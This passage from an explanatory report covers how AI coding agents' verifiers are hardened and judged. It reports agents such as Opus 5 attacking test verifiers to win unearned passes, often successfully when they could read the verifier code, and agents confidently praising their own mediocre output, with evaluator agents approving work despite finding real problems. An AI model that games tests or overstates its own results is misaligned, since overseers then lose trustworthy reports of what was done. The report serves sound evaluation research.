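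| SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% → 84.5% | 71.2% → 27.5% | 92.9% → 71.8% |

Normal attempts passed about as often as before on Terminal-Bench, but their pass rate fell by four to eight points on SETA. Some of the SETA repairs probably rejected correct work. But the researchers did not check whether each normal pass was earned, so part of the drop could also come from the repairs blocking unearned passes. On KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics processors, attacks without access to the code almost disappeared, and normal pass rates changed by no more than two points.

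Separation alone reduced the success rate of Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 30.1% when the model couldn't see the verifier's code, but only from 99.3% to 96.1% when it could. A sandbox stops an agent from tampering with the tests but doesn't fix gaps in them. Even after all the repairs, most of Opus 5's attacks succeeded when it could read the code, so hiding the code still matters.

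Without the three checks on repairs, the pass rate of Opus 5's normal attempts on Terminal-Bench fell to 71.2%, although its attacks also succeeded somewhat less often. One faulty repair accepted all 11 saved solutions to a task but failed to copy a file that a new correct solution needed. Testing only the saved solutions would have missed this problem, but the new agent's attempt exposed it, and the system revised the repair.

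A team without an automated system can follow the same steps by hand. It can save the wrong solution, repair the verifier, and rerun it on the whole collection to confirm that correct solutions still pass. A repair can also make old scores out of date. Liu and colleagues regraded existing solutions when they had changed only the verifier, but reran the agents when the repair added information to the task.

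### Agents as judges

A team may want a language model to judge qualities that ordinary tests can't measure. The agent that did the work is a poor choice of judge. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own output confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design but also affected tasks with clear right answers.

In its experiments with agents that build complete applications, Anthropic therefore added a separate evaluator agent. It opened the program in a browser, clicked through it like a user, and graded its functionality, visual design, code quality and depth. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the evaluator returned the work to the building agent with an explanation. The two agents agreed beforehand on what each stage had to achieve, and one stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria.

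The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real problems but then justified approving the work anyway, and it rarely tried unusual inputs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and revised its instructions. It took several rounds before he found the grading reasonable. He considers tuning an evaluator this way much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. The evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly.

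In one comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose games didn't respond to the player's input. A system with an evaluator built one that worked, but cost over 20 times as much. The second system also had a planning agent, and each system ran only once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. With the stronger Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept the evaluator but ran it only once, at the end. It concluded that the evaluator was worth its cost only for tasks the model couldn't reliably do alone.

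Anthropic's guide to evaluations recommends grading with fixed rules wherever possible. Where a model has to judge, the guide suggests comparing its grades with those of experts, using a separate judge for each quality, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. It also advises grading the result instead of the agent's steps, because they often include valid methods that the test's author didn't expect.

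### Can agents write reliable verifiers?

A model could also write the verifier as ordinary code, which would take less compute to run and be easier to inspect than a model's judgement. Yin and colleagues tested 19 models on the 222 tasks that remained after their checks. Given each task and its environment, a model had to write a program that decides whether a solution is correct. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual correct ones and attempts to cheat.

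The models' verifiers were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79 to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with verifiers that accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones. Even so, if only one attempt in 20 were correct, about 60% of the solutions they accepted would be wrong.

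In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88 to 96% of false fails came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task, right or wrong. Such a verifier looks perfect when tested only with wrong solutions. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's verifier allowed only a fixed list of operations, which omitted a harmless query that the task permitted, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra hadn't included the query in its own tests or confirmed that any complete solution passed.

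Running one known correct solution would have revealed the faults in these verifiers, but the agents had to produce that solution themselves. On a retail task, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness first carried out the requested exchange to see the correct result. Its verifier accepted all nine correct solutions and rejected all eight wrong ones. In another harness, the same model based its verifier on an exchange it had never completed, and that verifier accepted none of the correct solutions. More reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

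Giving the agent a working program doesn't solve the problem either. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen et al., 2026) gave four coding agents a written requirement and a program that was supposed to meet it, and asked them to write tests for that requirement. It then ran those tests on several correct versions of the program and on one that broke the requirement in a way the project's own tests had missed. No agent wrote tests that accepted every correct version and rejected the broken one on more than 63% of the 291 tasks.

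The agents caught the broken program more often than that, but their tests also demanded details that the requirement didn't mention, apparently copied from the program they were given. When the researchers supplied a faulty program instead, the share of tasks with entirely correct verdicts fell by 19 to 31 points. This suggests writing the tests from the specification before the agent sees any code. However, the models in VerifierBench rejected much correct work even without seeing a reference solution, so a person should at least check the tests against several correct solutions.

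Models can also look for faults in existing tests. *SpecGuard* (2026) is a tool that tries to show, with a formal proof if possible, that a test contradicts its task. Its developers tried it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 real tests that people had reported as wrong on GitHub and the developers had confirmed were wrong. It found a conflict in nine, found none in one, and reached no conclusion on the other twelve. The trial included no sound tests, so it doesn't show how often the tool would wrongly flag one.
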